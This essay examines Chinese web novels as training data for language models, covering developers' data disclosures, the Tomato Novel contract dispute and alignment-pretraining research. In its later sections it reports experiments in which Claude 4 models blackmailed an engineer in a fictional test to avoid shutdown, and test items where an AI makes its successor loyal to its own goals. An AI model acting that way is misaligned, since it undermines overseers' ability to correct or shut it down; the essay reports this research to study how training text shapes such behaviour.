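Chinese online fiction is a large potential source of training text. Zheng (2026), in *Media Integration and Skill Transformation in the Creation of Online Literature*, cites a count of 45.8 million works of online literature at the end of 2025, well above the Chinese Writers Association's figure. A program that copies open web pages would probably collect free novels, the free opening chapters of paid ones, and pirated copies.

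Some of the most detailed disclosures date from 2021. A paper on ERNIE 3.0, a language model from the search company Baidu, listed novels as a separate category with nearly 100 billion tokens (the word pieces that models process), a little under a fifth of the collection. But Baidu repeated encyclopedia articles and several smaller categories to give them more weight, so novels made up a smaller share of the text used in training than of the collection. Huawei's paper on its PanGu-α model listed 299 gigabytes of e-books in a 1.1-terabyte collection, and included novels, history and poetry among the e-books' subjects.

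Later reports on much larger models gave less detail. Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3 mentions books among the 36 trillion tokens of training text but does not give their share. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens and did not break them down by source. DeepSeek disclosed more about an earlier model that reads images of pages, for which it took 180,000 Chinese e-books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library.

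Chinese models have therefore very likely been trained on many novels, but whether a particular model was trained on *The First Order* is usually a guess. An outsider can check by giving the model a passage from the novel and asking it to continue. If it reproduces the next page word for word, the text was almost certainly in its training data. A model that fails this test may still have been trained on the novel without memorizing it.

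### The Tomato Novel dispute

A developer can also ask authors for permission to train on their work. In July 2024 Tomato Novel, which belongs to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, asked its authors to sign an extra agreement about AI. *ByteDance's Literature Platform AI Training Supplemental Contract Meets Resistance* (Lv, 2024) reports that the agreement would let the platform use all or part of their works to build databases, train models and develop technologies that do not exist yet. *Online novel platform embroiled in controversy for collecting AI training material* (Global Times, 2024) adds that the terms covered outlines, characters, cover images and authors' personal information.

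Authors objected that they would be training their own competitors. Some feared that a platform full of AI text would start flagging human originals as plagiarism. Posts about the protest had more than 18 million views on Weibo, according to Asia IP's *ByteDance web novel platform's AI clause sparks author outrage* (2024).

Tomato replied that it only wanted to build tools to help authors, for example by suggesting character names. It let authors who had already signed withdraw, and later dropped the AI terms from its contract. You Yunting, a lawyer in Shanghai, told Lv that imposing such terms without the authors' agreement could amount to changing a contract unilaterally. Li Zonghui, a specialist in AI law, was less critical, telling Global Times that Tomato had tried to follow China's 2023 rules on generative AI by seeking authorisation, but should have offered the authors a share of the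 profits. Tomato's request does suggest that it was trying to comply, since a company that meant to copy the novels secretly would have had no reason to ask.

The dispute is good evidence that ByteDance wanted its authors' novels for training. It is not known whether any of its models had already been trained on them. A licence would also have given ByteDance outlines and character lists, which pirated copies lack and which can teach a model how a story of several hundred chapters fits together.

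### How much one long novel weighs

Developers usually clean a collection before training. They remove duplicates, so a novel with fifty pirated copies may count only once or twice, and they discard text that an automatic scorer rates as poor. Little is known about how these scorers treat web novels. A scorer that gives high ratings to encyclopedic prose may filter out much of the casual dialogue between a hero and his spaceship.

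The developer also cuts long texts into pieces, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used pieces of up to 2,048 tokens for most of the training of its experimental models and up to 16,384 tokens near the end.

The table gives a rough estimate of how length affects a novel's weight in training text. Yang (2026) reports in *Can the Leading Web-Novel Platforms' Crackdown on AI Last?* that short web stories usually have 10,000 to 20,000 Chinese characters, while web novels for men tend to start at a million. The table assumes 15,000 characters for a short story, 3 million for a long novel, and 1.5 characters per token, though the number of characters per token varies between models. It also includes the longest-running title on Qidian.

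| Text | Characters | Tokens | Pieces of 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short story | 15,000 | 10,000 | 5 |
| Long web novel | 3 million | 2 million | about 980 |
| Longest-running Qidian title | 41 million | about 27 million | about 13,300 |

The long novel supplies as many tokens as 200 short stories, assuming the same number of characters per token. Pretraining doesn't give prize-winning fiction extra weight, so a forgotten serial could have more influence on a model than one of Xia Jia's stories.

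If half a per cent of a long novel is about AI, the novel contains as much text about AI as the short story does, even if the short story is about AI throughout. In a novel of 1,500 chapters, at 2,000 characters a chapter, that is between seven and eight chapters.

Popularity can make up for a lack of length. Two thousand reviews of 1,000 tokens each would equal a novel of two million tokens, and a program that removes duplicates would keep them because they are worded differently. *The Wandering Earth 2* probably reaches models mainly through what its many viewers write about it on sites such as Douban. A long novel could therefore easily supply more training text than a shorter story that critics admire, but it would not so easily supply more than the writing about a blockbuster.

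Cutting training text into pieces of 16,384 tokens also favours the short story, which fits into one piece, while the novel fills more than 120. The passage where Lei nearly destroys civilisation might fall in one piece and the reformed Fanxing might appear in another, with no sign that they are the same machine. A model trained on these pieces would learn how a dangerous AI talks without learning that this one changes.

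### Chinese novels in English data

Chinese web novels may also reach models through English translations. *Scaling stories* (Yan, 2026) reports nearly 200 million active readers abroad in 2025 and overseas revenue of 5.64 billion yuan. *The Challenges and Ethics of AI Translation* (Qi and Li) cites an industry count of more than 6,000 translated works by 2024. AI translated 2,000 of these that year, twenty times as many as the year before, and 42 of the 100 bestselling titles were AI translations.

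English training collections consist largely of web pages, so they probably include some of these chapters, though Qi and Li did not check. The chapters would be hard to find because AI translation can change the characters' names. In one bestseller, the AI translator renamed Chen Chu "Jack Clark" and Zhang Xiaolan "Doris Raven", so a search for Chinese names would miss both. It also switched between names for a six-horned creature, and readers wondered how a salamander had become a dragon. The training data for a mostly English model may include more Chinese fiction than its developers realise, some of it badly garbled.

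### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice and colleagues tested whether descriptions of AI in the training text affect how a model behaves when acting as an AI. They trained four versions of a fairly small English-language model, each on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary text. For the second, they cut about 9 per cent of the pretraining text to remove most discussion of AI, including passages about hostile fictional machines such as HAL. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, in which AIs behaved badly for the third version and well for the fourth. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the total and imitated news articles, research papers, textbooks, science fiction and film plots.

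The models then answered 4,174 questions, each with a choice between two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor, as Zero does with One, must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The second choice counts as misaligned, meaning that it goes against what the developers intend. The researchers based the invented documents on 2,671 of the questions and held back the other 1,503 to see whether the effect would spread to new situations.

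| What the model read | Misaligned answers, questions with matching documents | Misaligned answers, new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with little about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would produce the misaligned answer half the time, so the first version's rate of 45 per cent was close to chance. Documents about badly behaved AIs raised the third version's rate to about 50 per cent on the questions they matched and made no difference on the new ones. Documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect. If novels worked in the same way, a developer worried about MOSS would do better to add stories about helpful machines than to delete every mention of it.

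But novels may not work the same way. Tice and colleagues also tried two collections made up entirely of stories, adding each to the last part of pretraining. One contained 5,219 texts based on out-of-copyright fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. The other had 28,872 stories about a virtuous character with a special symbol for a name. Both did much worse than the invented documents.

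The researchers suggest three possible reasons. Many of a story's tokens describe scenery, plot and other characters, while most of the invented documents dealt directly with what an AI should do and why. The documents also resembled the test questions. And a small model may not be able to apply the good behavior of Huck's companion to a decision about its own successor. All three reasons would apply to web novels, which usually contain a lot of plot.

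### Anthropic's stories about good machines

Stories worked better at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to stop him from shutting them down. They concluded that the models' safety training, which was mostly ordinary chat, had not prepared them for situations where they could act on their own. The models therefore treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI would in one, a pattern they had probably learned from science fiction.

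Some evidence for this comes from a related test about sabotaging cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training seems to have tied good behaviour partly to the character of Claude. If so, a model asked to play MOSS might behave more like MOSS does in the film and less as it was trained to, though nobody in this study tried it.

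To change the models' expectations, Kutasov and colleagues had a language model write stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic explains how Claude should behave. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories reduced misbehaviour significantly, even though they weren't about blackmail. With a larger set that combined such stories with documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, but the documents may have caused much of that reduction.

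Another set had about 12,000 stories, many of them about ordinary difficult conversations, in which the AI sets boundaries, copes with self-criticism and stays calm. Adding these to the earlier material reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

Stories may help because a narrator can explain why the machine makes its decisions. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on thousands of examples in which an AI resists temptation, and its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. By this standard, the tale of Yan Shi's performer would make poor training material, because readers never learn why the performer winked.

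The two teams' results don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic's models were far more capable, and its stories followed a specific set of principles and described the AI's thinking. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features matter, and that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work. If so, ordinary novels with friendly robots might also be useful.

Chinese popular fiction contains enough text for this kind of training. The 14 million tokens of stories Anthropic used are only about half the length of the longest-running Qidian title. But Anthropic trained its model on the stories in concentrated form after pretraining, while a novel in an ordinary training collection is one text among trillions of tokens. To match the 1 per cent share that Tice and colleagues used in pretraining, a developer would need about 2,500 long web novels devoted entirely to how AI behaves.

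### Does the effect survive later training?

After pretraining, developers give commercial models a great deal of further training to make their answers useful and safe. This could erase whatever the models learned from novels. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, further training did not erase the effect of the invented documents. All four versions of the model received the same further training, and the researchers then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. On the questions with matching documents, the version pretrained on ordinary text still gave the misaligned answer 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the version pretrained on documents about well-behaved AIs.

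Surprisingly, the version trained on text about badly behaved AIs ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has already learned what it looks like. If they are right, a few stories about murderous robots in the collection might even be useful.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their constitution documents also lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. Their finding is better evidence about commercial models because it comes from a company that trains them. Tice and colleagues used simpler further training than the leading companies do. They also relied on multiple-choice questions and could train each version only once, so some smaller differences may be due to chance.

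### The same model in Chinese and English

These results may not hold in Chinese. In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (2025), Lu, Song and Zhang asked OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE the same questions in Chinese and English. The models' answers gave more weight to relationships and context in Chinese, and to individuals and their separate traits in English. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Buyl and colleagues asked a range of models to describe controversial political figures. The same model's assessment of a person could differ depending on the language.

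So a model may well behave somewhat differently in Chinese and English. But neither team asked models to write about robots or respond to a threat of shutdown, and neither traced the differences to fiction. Chinese newspapers, textbooks and forum posts also differ from English ones, and models are trained on all of them.

An inexpensive first test would be to prompt several models for hundreds of stories about AI in each language. Translators could then put all the stories into one language, and readers could judge them without knowing which language each was written in. If the Chinese stories had more treaties and less violence, that would fit the contrast that critics draw between Chinese and Western fiction, but it would not show that novels caused the difference.

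To find the cause, researchers would have to vary the novels. They could take one model that reads both languages and continue its pretraining on five different sets of text of equal length:

1. Chinese novels in which machines are loyal or learn to behave well
2. Chinese novels in which machines turn on people or, as in System novels, order them about
3. Chinese novels of the same genres and years with no intelligent machines
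4. English translations of the first set
5. Ordinary Chinese web pages

The researchers would then give every version the same further training. They would test each version in both languages before and after this training. The tests would look at the stories it writes about AI and at what it does when it has a task, some tools and an opportunity to misbehave. The researchers would repeat the procedure several times to allow for chance.

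The first three versions would behave alike if only the style of web fiction mattered, but the first and second would behave differently if the portrayal of machines mattered. The fourth would show whether a story about a Chinese robot has the same effect in English. A model might write about murderous robots while behaving well itself, so the experiment needs both kinds of test.

The experiment would be affordable for a well-funded laboratory. When Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AIs at the end of pretraining, the model gave misaligned answers about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when they included the documents throughout. On the assumptions above, 500 million tokens is about 250 long web novels. Getting permission to use them might be harder, given how Tomato's authors reacted.

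### When models write the novels

Language models now write some of the fiction that later models may be trained on. *Web Novelists Are Trapped in AI Flavour, and So Are the Platforms* (Liu Sixuan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 alone, the fiction platform Tomato refused to sign more than 100,000 books it considered low in quality. Careless use of AI was one of the platform's main targets, though not all of the books came from AI. A former Tomato recruiter told Liu that there were far too many uploads for human editors, so AI did most of the checking.

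A novelist whom Yang calls Zhou Yiming knows a man with dozens of accounts who can publish over a hundred novels in a month. The man thinks of a premise, has an AI tool outline the opening and supervises the first twenty chapters or so. The tool then continues without supervision. In his best months he has earned more than 100,000 yuan. Zhou used AI for about half a year but stopped, partly because his daily readers had fallen from more than 500 to fewer than 100.

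Zhou noticed that an AI writing a novel tends to forget the plot and the characters' personalities after several hundred thousand Chinese characters. This is a particular problem for stories about loyal machines, where a robot might betray its owner late in the book only because the model has forgotten that they were friends.

In August 2026 Qidian took a group of novels off its rankings, including dozens from the front page, and stopped recommending them because it thought they relied too heavily on AI. It left them online, where a developer's program could still copy them. Developers who want only human writing also can't rely on the platforms' judgements. One author with nearly 100,000 readers told Liu Sixuan that Tomato had wrongly classed her novel as low-quality padding, although she had not used AI.

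In June more than 1,200 web novelists signed an open letter against plagiarism, especially the use of AI to rewrite other people's books. *Chinese web writers stand up against AI plagiarism to protect originality* (Ji, 2026) reports that the signatories included Huishuohua de Zhouzi, who invented Zero and One.

The loop's effect on later models is still partly a guess. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on other models' output gradually lose the rarer features of the original text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that this decline largely stops if developers keep the human text and add the models' output to it. Web fiction is probably closer to the second case, since the old novels remain available. But Zheng worries that AI tools reinforce whatever is already popular. If so, the unusual machines, such as a robot that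 asks for a divorce or plans to write a novel, would become rarer first.

The loop also affects authors who don't use AI. A novelist whom Liu Sixuan calls Cheng Miao tries to avoid habits that readers associate with AI, including short sentences and too many dashes. She sometimes rejects the first word that comes to mind in case it sounds like a machine's choice. A future model trained only on human novels would therefore still be trained on prose that earlier models had influenced.
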